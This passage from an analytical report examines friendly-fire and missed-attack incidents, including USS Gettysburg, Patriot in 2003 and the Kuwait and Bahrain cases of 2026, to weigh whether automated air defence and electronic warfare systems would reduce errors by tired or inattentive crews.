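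- An E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that carries a large surveillance radar, had a radar fault of its own.

The jets therefore appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that watchkeepers did not know the IFF system was failing. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed to the incident, but this is hard to reconcile with the faults its own article lists and the passages of the investigation that TWZ quotes.

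The mistake was avoidable despite the bad data. Investigators found that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly. The captain had lost situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it.

#### The five minutes without an order

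At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled as a missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of possible friendly fire spread among the staff, but the battle watch captain, the officer supervising their watch, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

The second missile left the ship 92 seconds after the first, so an order to hold fire within about a minute might have prevented the second launch. Investigators also said the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They thought people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not challenge the decision firmly enough. Some people did call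 for a cease-fire, but those on the cruiser did not hear the calls or ignored them.

A machine might have been most useful at this point. The lawyer spotted a conflict between two labels for the same object, and software can check every track continuously for such conflicts. It could also block a launch until someone resolves the conflict. But the ships would need a working data link to compare their labels, and theirs had been failing for weeks. With a poor link, such a block would delay some shots at real missiles.

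#### What investigators concluded about fatigue

Accounts of the investigation differ in how much weight they give to fatigue. A Business Insider article, reprinted by Ubirata Online, says investigators noted that crew fatigue "may have played a role". Task & Purpose quotes their finding that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch team's grasp of events. WHRO says without qualification that fatigue was a factor, and adds that some people had been on watch for more than nine hours. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention fatigue. It attributes the error to a lack of joint training, a lack of firm challenge aboard the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group.

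The two accounts closest to the investigators' wording both use "may", so fatigue is best treated as a possible contributor. Investigators were more definite about other accidents on the same deployment. After a cable for stopping aircraft broke in May 2025 and a jet fell into the sea, they wrote that fatigue "was contributory" to maintenance shortcuts. The Aviationist reports that fatigue also contributed to the Truman's collision with a merchant ship that February. The Navy had tightened its rest rules after the destroyer collisions of 2017, but John Cordle, a retired captain who worked on the rules, told WHRO that carrier strike groups do not apply them in the same way.

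Replacing tired watchkeepers did not solve the problem either. The shift changed in the Gettysburg's information centre while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that the IFF system was faulty. More frequent shift changes would have kept operators fresher, but they would also have meant more handovers at which such a fact could get lost. Reading aloud a written list of current faults at each handover would have taken almost no effort.

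#### Too much faith in the equipment

Investigators also criticised the crew for trusting their equipment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they found people at every level partly at fault for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Marine Corps Times quotes a similar finding, that the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

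The accident therefore doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about delegation. Advocates can point out that people misread the situation after long hours on watch, but critics can reply that they did so partly because they trusted machines that had failed without their noticing. A machine that took over the captain's decision would have had the same unreliable IFF and link data, and would have needed a rule for interpreting "unknown". If its designers had programmed it to fire at fast unknown contacts heading for the carrier, it would probably have attacked the jets too. Automated Patriot batteries did shoot down two friendly jets, one British and one American, in 2003.

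The cruiser may have had an automatic safeguard against this kind of mistake. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post written before the investigation came out, claims that the ship's missile system sends an encrypted IFF query before every shot and will not fire if it receives a friendly reply. If this is correct, a tireless check ran before both shots and stopped neither. Such a safeguard depends on the ship's IFF system, which the watch team did not know was unreliable.

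According to TWZ, a Navy official told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was present "across the board", not just on the Gettysburg. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting weaknesses in Aegis. Unlike a tired crew misreading a screen, a defect in shared software can mislead the crew of every ship that carries it.

The automation most likely to have prevented the shootdown is a monitor that detects a failing IFF system and warns everyone on watch. People tend to neglect repetitive work such as checking equipment, and a false warning would only make the crew more cautious for a few minutes. The monitor would also have helped the captain whether or not he was tired.

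### Three jets over Kuwait

On 1 March 2026, soon after the drone strike on Port Shuaiba, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, first said Kuwaiti air defences had destroyed the jets by mistake, and many people assumed this meant missiles fired from the ground.

The Wall Street Journal then reported that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the three American F-15s, as The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) recounts. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the early findings, and Reuters could not verify its account, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Damage to at least one jet looked more like that from a small missile fired from behind than from a large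 one fired from the ground. The official statement and the press reports may both be true, since fighters can be part of a country's air defences.

Kuwait accepted responsibility, but the cause is less clear. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, investigators were checking whether the IFF equipment had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the American flight routes and whether the two forces could talk to each other. The sky was full of aircraft, missiles and drones, and jamming may have interfered with communications. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire, which confirms the kind of accident but not its cause.

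An automatic block on firing could have saved all three F-15Es if they were sending correct IFF codes and the pilot overlooked them. If the codes were missing or jammed, the block would not have been triggered. If the Kuwaitis did not know the flight routes, the remedy was to share a flight plan with them before take-off.

According to the Journal's source, the Kuwaiti forces were on edge because a drone had just got through. Within a short time of that attack, three friendly aircraft were also attacked in Kuwaiti airspace. Making the defences quicker to fire could not have stopped the drone, since no radar had picked it up, but it would have made the attack on the friendly aircraft more likely.

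### The causes compared

| Accident | Tiredness | Inattention | Bad data | Would automation have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Sheffield, 1982 | Not a main finding | Yes: officers absent or slow to react | Partly: own warning receiver drowned out, but another ship gave warning | Probably, by firing chaff |
| USS Stark, 1987 | Not a main finding | Yes: the team missed the jet's turn | No: the crew knew about the aircraft | Possibly, with the automatic gun on and a clear line of fire |
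| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Unlikely | Attention fixed on an expected attack | Mostly good, apart from one misleading IFF reply | Yes, by showing the climb; uncertain for automatic fire |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Unknown | Yes, if the crew forgot to realign the radar | Yes, on Iran's account | Only with an independent check |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Unknown | Uncertain | Probably no detection | Probably not without a better sensor and a weapon |
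| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Possible contributor | Yes: the crew missed warning signs | Yes: faulty IFF and data link | Yes, by reporting the faults; doubtful for automatic fire |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: no detection | Not without a better sensor |
| Kuwait F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Possible IFF or communications failure | Depends on the cause |

None of these cases shows fatigue as the main cause, although people may have been tired in the cases marked "unknown". Inattention appears more often, and the two missed attacks of the 1980s are the strongest examples in favour of a machine. For the wrong shots, the most promising remedies are aids that would have shown people what they had overlooked. The three inquiries into those shots give little reason to think that taking the decision away from people would have been enough to prevent them.

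Eight accidents cannot show how often any of these things happens, because investigators study the watches that went wrong. We know that someone on the Gettysburg shouted "abort" only because the ship had already fired twice and was investigated. According to a chart in that investigation, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Most of those times, crews presumably identified the threat correctly or held their fire, some after many hours on watch, but no comparable inquiry records how they did it.

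Whether an error becomes an accident also depends on luck. In February 2024 the crew of a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone, and the missiles failed to reach it only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

Even a much longer list of accidents would need a comparison with ordinary watches to show whether fatigue raises the risk. Suppose investigators found tired crews in half of all accidents. They would find the same share if fatigue made no difference and half of all crews were tired on an ordinary day. But if only a tenth of crews are usually tired, accidents would be nine times as frequent on tired watches as on rested ones.

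## Automating air defence

Some of the oldest automatic weapons still in service are air defence systems. Armed forces have used them in several wars, and the record of their performance includes machines that worked well at one step of an engagement and badly at another.

### One engagement, step by step

The table follows a single missile flying towards a ship or a ground battery. People and machines share the work at each step.

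| Step | Machine | Person | Lapse that automation removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks out an echo from noise and clutter | Sets the radar's coverage and sensitivity | Overlooking a faint or brief contact |
| Form a track | Joins successive echoes and calculates course, speed and height | Corrects tracks that split, merge or change number | Failing to update a position or notice a turn |
| Identify | Sends an IFF query and compares the track with stored criteria | Adds outside information, such as flight plans | Forgetting a query or skipping a criterion |
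| Rank the threat | Calculates time to impact and puts threats in order | Changes the order when the mission requires it | Watching one threat while a nearer one approaches |
| Assign a weapon | Works out which launcher can reach the target and sends it the data | Confirms or changes the choice | Choosing late, or choosing a launcher that cannot reach |
| Fire | Launches at once, or waits for approval | Approves or vetoes the shot | Reacting too slowly |
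| Assess | Checks whether the target is still flying | Decides whether to fire again | Failing to notice that the target survived |

Automation helps a tired or inattentive crew most in the first two steps. An automatic alert for tracks turning towards the ship would have warned the USS Stark's watch team of the turn they missed.

In exchange, the crew gives up its immediate view of the evidence. In a Patriot battery, the US Army's main system against aircraft and missiles, computers classify each object and display their conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The operators have to ask for the evidence behind them. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, describes a crew of two. A tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile.

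Identification is harder to automate than detection. Radar can measure an aircraft's speed, height and course, but it cannot show who owns the aircraft or what its pilot intends. IFF helps if the aircraft's equipment works. Crews also rely on flight plans, radio calls and knowledge of what friendly forces are doing. Software can help when an inattentive officer forgets to check a flight plan, but only if somebody has entered the plan into the system.

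Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, which gives them a last chance to correct a false alarm if they recognise it within seconds.

### How many seconds a crew has

A low-flying missile stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. For a ship's radar, the usual approximation is:

*Horizon in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with heights in metres*

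A ship's radar 16 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 4 metres above the water only once it is within about 25 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, would then reach the ship in about 83 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres a second would reach it in about 28.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because their own missile needs time to fly out:

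*Time to decide = (detection range − interception range) ÷ missile speed − interception range ÷ interceptor speed*

If they want to hit the attacker at least 5 kilometres away, and their interceptor averages 900 metres a second, they have about 61 seconds against the slower missile and 17 against the faster one. A ten-second lapse would use up a sixth of the longer period and more than half of the shorter one.

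Bertuccelli estimates that a Patriot engagement takes roughly 50 to 100 seconds: 20 to detect a launch, 10 to 60 to verify and identify it, and 20 to select a launcher and load its missile with data. The Iraqi ballistic missiles he considered flew for three to seven minutes, so a crew would have enough time. If a ship's crew needed as long for each step, they would have about 21 seconds to identify the slower missile, and would run out of time against the faster one before they could begin identifying it.

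The short warning time is a stronger reason for automatic fire than tiredness is, since even a rested crew cannot work through every step in 17 seconds. That time depends heavily on how high the radar is. For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the same formula gives a horizon of about 234 kilometres, which the slower missile would take 13 minutes to cover. A navy that keeps a radar aircraft overhead therefore has less need to let the ship fire by itself, as long as the aircraft's radar and data link work.

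### Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx

The US Navy's Aegis system lets a ship's captain automate the tiring parts of a watch while leaving the decision to fire with the crew. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its main functions. The crew can activate stored rules, which the Navy calls doctrines, separately or together. One rule sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area. Another assigns identities based on a track's location, course, speed and IFF reply, and a third removes tracks that look like clutter from the display. A further setting flags threats for the crew to engage by hand. Only the Auto-Special setting fires without further human action. It engages targets that meet preset parameters, and a sailor can still halt it.

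Patriot's software can similarly identify tracks automatically. In semi-automatic mode, it ranks threats and an operator authorises each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless somebody stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, called the automatic mode mostly "all-or-none". Once operators switched it on, they had few points at which they could influence an engagement.

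Kahn and colleagues place more weight on policy than on design. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track even when Aegis could do it alone. But people can also follow crude rules. Under a 1991 Navy training manual, crews who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply were to "assume that the contact is an enemy". USS Vincennes shot down an airliner despite the Navy's preference for human judgement.

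The Phalanx gun, a ship's last-ditch defence, has its own radar. Once the crew enable its automatic mode, it searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks the result without waiting for approval. Its useful range is only about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile covers in five seconds at 300 metres a second and in under two at 900. Nobody could approve each burst in that time. The crew decide earlier whether to enable the gun, and they can get that decision wrong through inattention; the Stark's crew had left theirs in standby.

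### Why a narrow task suits a machine

Hawley traced Patriot's automatic mode to an older system, Safeguard, which the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the system was meant for nuclear war. Patriot's engineers adapted this engagement logic for the lower atmosphere, where airliners, friendly jets, helicopters and drones fly alongside enemy aircraft. Hawley's early studies for the Army found the logic too "brittle" for this setting, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the first Patriot units entered service in 1984, the Army told them not to use automatic mode.

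Identifying targets is easier for a gun that fires only at small, fast objects heading straight for the ship from close by. Few friendly aircraft behave like that, and the gun's own radar supplies most of the data it needs. Waiting for better information is also likely to lead to the loss of the ship. Identifying aircraft at 60 kilometres leaves more time to get help, but many more of the objects detected are friendly.

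Even the narrow task depends on people keeping friendly aircraft out of the line of fire. In a 1996 exercise, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was firing its Phalanx gun at a target towed by an American A-6 attack aircraft. The gun hit the aircraft instead, and both crew members ejected and survived. The A-6 was a fast object close to the ship, which is what the gun was designed to shoot at.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

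The Army changed its mind about Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley accepts that they needed it, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated to direct by hand. But he thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent about the mode in general. That success was also disputed. Bertuccelli quotes a Patriot officer who said the system could shoot down "anything that flies", and Theodore Postol of MIT, who put its interception rate at "possibly even 0%".

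During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed allied aircraft, killing three people. The nine successes are the Army's own count.

#### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's accident summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, says the battery had wrongly identified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and would have threatened the battery itself. A British defence minister told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence (Caplin, 2004).

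The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were a large part of the problem. Programmers had based them on many kinds from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent, according to the board of inquiry's text in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a pilots' forum thread. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

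Other safeguards also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, although it appeared to the crew to be working. The battery was also operating "autonomously", meaning separately from the wider command network; the term did not refer to its level of automation. The board thought a better picture of other air traffic would probably have helped the operators recognise a friendly jet with a faulty IFF.

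Hawley (2007) says the operators had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British inquiry put the time at about one minute, according to *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents. In ten seconds, an operator could do little more than accept or reject the computer's label. A minute would have allowed some checking if the crew had been taught to doubt the computer.

#### The F/A-18

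After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. They kept some batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers into standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley (2017) explains that the director meant only to prepare them. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

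The person kept in the chain of command to prevent an automatic mistake thus gave the order that set it off. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight and that the launch crew may never have known they were firing at an aircraft.

#### A third incident, and what the percentages mean

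*Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. The 18 percent figure covers only aircraft that Patriot shot down, so it excludes the incident on 25 March, when a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, without hurting anyone.

Neither percentage is the chance that Patriot would misclassify a friendly aircraft. Suppose software recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. If it tracks 20,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, and fires at everything it labels a missile, it will make about two wrong engagements and nine correct ones. The share of wrong engagements is again about 18 percent, even though the software classified 99.99 percent of the friendly flights correctly. A system that tracks many friendly aircraft and few missiles needs an extremely low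 error rate before it is safe to let it fire.

#### Vigilance, training and design

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then commander of the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain the shootdowns. Hawley recalls in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that Vane complained of a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews and an "unwarranted trust in automation". Vane was describing the problem before Hawley's investigation began, though people sometimes attribute these phrases to the investigation itself.

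Hawley's team agreed that the crews had relied too much on the machine, but blamed this on decisions that others had made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to catch the software's errors. Nobody had established what that would require or whether people could do it. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and the Army did not cover it in training, so operators had little reason to suspect it.

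Training made matters worse. The Army's inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and Hawley reports a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly to fight ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had declined. The Army had also reduced crews' training and experience after 1991 because it believed automation required less skill.

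*Machine Failing* mainly blames the way the Pentagon buys software. The manufacturer, Raytheon, developed Patriot's upgrades in a fixed sequence of specification, design, building and testing. Operators could give proper feedback only near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced crews had too little time and information to overrule the poor identification system. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

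Hawley agrees with much of this and also criticises the procurement process, but disagrees about how much a better crew could have achieved with the same machine. For the Tornado, the evidence favours *Machine Failing*, especially if the operators had only ten seconds. The software's criteria were too broad, the jet's IFF had probably failed, and the battery lacked a wider picture. The argument for training is stronger in the F/A-18 case, since a director who understood the modes would have phrased his order differently. But a clear warning on the display that "ready" meant "fire" might have helped as much.

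Neither explanation gives fatigue an important role. The list of contributory factors in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* does not include it, although the Tornado was shot down just before three in the morning, when one might expect tired operators to make mistakes. Operators may have been inattentive in that they did not question what was on their screens, but the original errors came from a radar and a computer.

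#### What the Army changed

As an immediate remedy after the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot batteries to get its permission for every engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile can arrive before permission does. The rule kept batteries from firing on false alarms, but it would probably also have kept them from stopping some real missiles. The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them.

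Later the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Crews therefore no longer have to use standby to stop the system from firing automatically. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board had found that Patriot had too much autonomy and recommended that troops play a greater part in choosing targets.

Despite the changes, Hawley's team saw crews repeat the same kinds of friendly-fire error far too often when the Army tested new Patriot software a few years later. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. He nevertheless supports a high level of automation against a large ballistic missile attack, because operators who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed.

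### Drones in Ukraine and the Red Sea

Slow drones, unlike fast missiles, give a crew plenty of time to think, but there can be too many for the crew to handle. A propeller-driven Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses against Ukraine, flies at about 50 metres a second, so a crew that detects one at 25 kilometres has more than eight minutes to respond. If each drone takes an operator 30 seconds, one operator can deal with 16 in that time, and any others get through. On one night in September 2025, Ukraine's air force counted more than 800 drones and decoys.

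Many of these attacks come at night and last for hours. Ukraine has relied partly on mobile teams with machine guns, searchlights and thermal sights, and some volunteers go to ordinary jobs in the morning. They lose sleep and spend long periods watching an empty sky, so this is one of the best cases for a machine that finds and follows targets. The task also suits automation because a slow, low-flying aircraft in closed airspace is seldom friendly. The main exceptions are Ukraine's own drones and helicopters.

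Ukrainian companies have built turrets in which software detects a drone, follows it and aims a machine gun. The developers of one, Sky Sentinel, said in 2025 that a prototype had shot down several Shaheds, but calculating a hit rate would also require the number of attempts. Interceptor drones are a cheaper alternative to missiles. A pilot usually steers one towards its target by video, and on some models software takes over for the final approach. A tired pilot then no longer has to steer precisely at the end, but each interceptor may still need a pilot until that point.

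Ukraine's air force publishes nightly totals of drones destroyed or suppressed by jamming. These totals come from one side in the war and aren't broken down by whether the weapon was automatic or the crew was tired, so they can't show whether automation has reduced misses caused by fatigue.

In the Red Sea, American warships have faced both drones and fast missiles. By the US Navy's account, USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over about ten hours in October 2023. In January 2024 a Houthi missile came within about a mile of USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it, according to US officials. At 300 metres a second, the missile would have been little more than five seconds away. Phalanx is meant for such close threats, but in their account the officials did not explain why longer-range defences had not stopped the missile earlier. USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly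 jets during the same campaign.

### The Gulf in 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, has tested air defences at many bases. The Atlantic reported that officers stationed in Germany had repeatedly recommended Ukrainian interceptor drones for bases in the Middle East and that Pentagon leaders had refused, according to News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026).

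No sensor detected the drone at Port Shuaiba, so interceptors would have had no target there, though they might have helped at other bases. The soldiers at the port had left their bunkers about 20 minutes before the strike, after loudspeakers announced an "all clear", according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

Early on 9 March, an explosion in the Mahazza neighbourhood on Sitra island, Bahrain, injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. US Central Command blamed an Iranian drone. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that an interceptor missile from a US-operated Patriot battery had passed over the neighbourhood, and that its explosion at low altitude had caused most of the damage.

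They relied on a video of the launch, satellite images and pictures of the damage. The video shows a missile flying low over the city and disappearing behind a building, and a flash appears 1.3 seconds later. They identified the battery as American because it had stood on the site since at least 2009, while Bahrain owned no Patriots until 2024. Reuters (2026) showed the analysis to three outside experts, who found no reason to dispute it.

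Bahrain's government then acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved, but said it had intercepted a drone in mid-air and saved lives. Neither government has produced evidence of a drone, and Reuters could not establish whether there was one. The researchers thought it more likely that the Patriot had exploded on its own than that it had hit a drone. They thought the missile's low path might be a sign of a fault, but could not rule out that the battery had fired it that way deliberately. Bahrain denied any malfunction.

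Reuters does not report whether the battery was in automatic mode or whether anyone on duty was tired, so the blast is not evidence for or against either explanation. It does show a gap in how forces count success, because an air defence unit can record an interception even if the missile that destroys a drone also wounds 32 people below. A crew or program that judged only whether the target was hostile would have identified it correctly and still caused the harm. Avoiding that harm requires also checking, before firing, where the interceptor and its debris will land.

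In November, Bahraini officials were still reporting that they had intercepted several Iranian attacks. They said falling shrapnel had caused damage, while Iranian officials claimed to have targeted two Patriot radars, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran says targeted 2 US Patriot radar systems in Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain also said an attack had hit an industrial facility and later reported two people injured, according to Al-Monitor's *Bahrain says Iran strikes industrial facility as air defences intercept attacks* (2026).

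## Automating electronic warfare

An electronic warfare receiver picks up signals but, unlike a radar, sends none, so it can detect only what others transmit. Machines took over most of this monitoring decades ago. Engineers are now trying to build systems that recognise signals nobody has catalogued and jam them without waiting for an operator.

### From a pulse to a warning

Most radars transmit hundreds or thousands of short pulses a second. The receiver measures each pulse's frequency, length and direction, then calculates how often the pulses repeat. The rise and fall in their strength also shows how the radar's antenna is scanning. Together, these measurements are distinctive enough to suggest the type of radar.

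Pulses from different radars arrive mixed together, so a computer first has to group those that share a bearing, a frequency and a regular spacing. If 200 radars are in range and each sends 1,000 pulses a second, a pulse arrives every five microseconds on average, which is too fast for even a well-rested person to sort. In 1972, US forces were already testing a receiver in combat that could process signals from up to 16 hostile radars.

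Dyess (1992), in *Operator Task Analysis of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare System*, studied the next steps on the AN/SLQ-32, which about 400 US naval vessels carried. The system compares each group of pulses with a library of known emitters and shows the operator a symbol for the matching type, or for "unknown" if nothing matches. On some versions, the operator can then jam the emitter as well as launch chaff.

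In 1992 the operator still did much of the identification by hand. He listened to the signal and looked at two other instruments. If the computer gave no answer, or he doubted the one it gave, he searched printed books. The onboard library held only a small part of what the Navy knew. Dyess estimated that during an identification the books took 63 percent of the operator's attention and the main screen took 20 percent. Looking up one candidate took about four and a half seconds.

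An Exocet missile's own radar starts transmitting two, four or six miles from the target. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives roughly 10 to 40 seconds later, and looking up three candidates would take 13 seconds. A bigger onboard library would have saved most of those 13 seconds without giving the machine any decisions to make.

Most operators preferred to work manually because they believed the automatic functions made mistakes, especially in identifying emitters. They may have had good reason. A year later the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in *Electronic Warfare* (1993) that the Navy had put the SLQ-32 into production before correcting faults found in its first operational tests.

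### Too few signals and too many

An operator on a quiet ocean may wait days for one hostile emitter, and may have stopped paying attention by the time it appears. An automatic alarm guards against this well if it seldom sounds for anything else. The operator on USS Stark had silenced his alarm because it sounded too often.

Near a busy coast, hundreds of emitters may appear at once. Even a rested operator cannot examine them all, and another alarm only adds to the workload. Software has to merge duplicates, rank what remains and leave some of it off the screen. This delegates more to the machine than an alarm does, because operators cannot question the ranking of signals they never see.

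Fox, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*, measured overload in a simplified form. Twenty-nine volunteers watched a simulated radar display and pressed a pedal when they noticed that jamming had made a hostile track vanish. This happened about once every half minute and lasted one to four seconds. The volunteers were right 96.5 percent of the time with two hostile tracks to follow, 89.5 percent with four and 78.3 percent with six.

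Accuracy also fell, from 96.3 to 79.7 percent, when the screen showed hundreds of friendly tracks. But participants always did the crowded versions last, so some of that drop could be due to tiredness. The comparison between two, four and six tracks is more reliable because the order was random. Software that kept a list of tracks could report every disappearance immediately, though it could not necessarily determine whether a jammer or a faulty radar was responsible.

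Automation can also make overload worse. In 2014 the US Navy tested an upgraded SLQ-32 on the destroyer USS Bainbridge. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that it detected and classified more threats than the old version. But it also created several tracks from one emitter, put some emitters in the wrong category and lost others after first detecting them. These faults "overwhelm and desensitize the operator to potential threats", the office wrote. The crew were also poorly trained, and some results were unreliable because the test team gave them so much help, for instance by pointing out which threats needed identifying.

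DOT&E credited an earlier upgrade with a better console with substantial improvements in detection, classification and response time. According to DOT&E, the Navy finished testing the later upgrade and approved it for full production in 2016.

Better displays are a cheaper way to fix part of the problem. In an experiment that Dyess reports, people using a simulation of the old black-and-white display took 5.3 seconds to select an emitter when a trial ended with 38 emitters on the screen, and 6.7 seconds when it ended with 126. Colour, clearer symbols and a map-like layout cut these times to 3.3 and 2.2 seconds. Oddly, people using the improved display were faster when it was more crowded, so the exact size of the gain is doubtful, but colour, symbols and layout each helped on average.

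No published controlled study appears to compare tired electronic warfare operators with an automated system. Fox and colleagues tested overload, with signals that came far too often to imitate a quiet watch. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) is closer in design because it varied both time on task and the reliability of the automation, but its 131 participants were doing surveillance with several simulated drones. The claim that automation reduces fatigue errors in electronic warfare therefore rests on general vigilance research and on reasoning about the task.

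### Systems that learn

A library contains only emitters that somebody has already recorded and analysed. If an enemy changes a radio's software, the library is out of date until specialists have captured the new signal and worked out how to jam it. "Cognitive electronic warfare" systems try to do this themselves during the mission.

The best-documented early programme is BLADE (Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Route Fifty's *DARPA seeks 'smart jammer' technology for combat* (2011) described its aim as detecting, analysing and countering radio transmissions in real time. According to DARPA's *BLADE*, the system was designed to characterise a new signal, devise a way to jam it, and judge from changes in the enemy's transmissions whether the jamming had worked. A sister programme, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, aimed to do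 much the same against radars. A DARPA manager told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that such systems would characterise a threat "on the fly".

In 2016 Lockheed Martin announced the results of BLADE's flight tests. The company and Raytheon had flown the software on a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, to collect signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) repeats Lockheed's statement that the system sensed, characterised and jammed adaptive communications. Intelligence Community News' *Lockheed Martin demonstrates adaptive communications jamming* adds that it did so "in minutes, not months".

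Neither account gives an error rate or the number of signals that the system missed or misidentified. The months in the comparison are the time taken by laboratory analysts, whose work is slow because it is difficult. The comparison is a good argument for faster adaptation, but it has little to do with errors made by tired operators on watch.

Other published results give figures or rankings. *Convolutional Neural Network Approach for Emitter Association using Channel Identification*, a 2024 paper on learning systems, cites an earlier claim of 98.7 percent accuracy in telling apart 58 emitters. That figure does not measure how the system would handle an emitter outside that set. In a US Army contest to classify unfamiliar signals, a team from The Aerospace Corporation beat 48 competitors by classifying the most signals correctly, but winning does not show that a system is good enough for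 combat.

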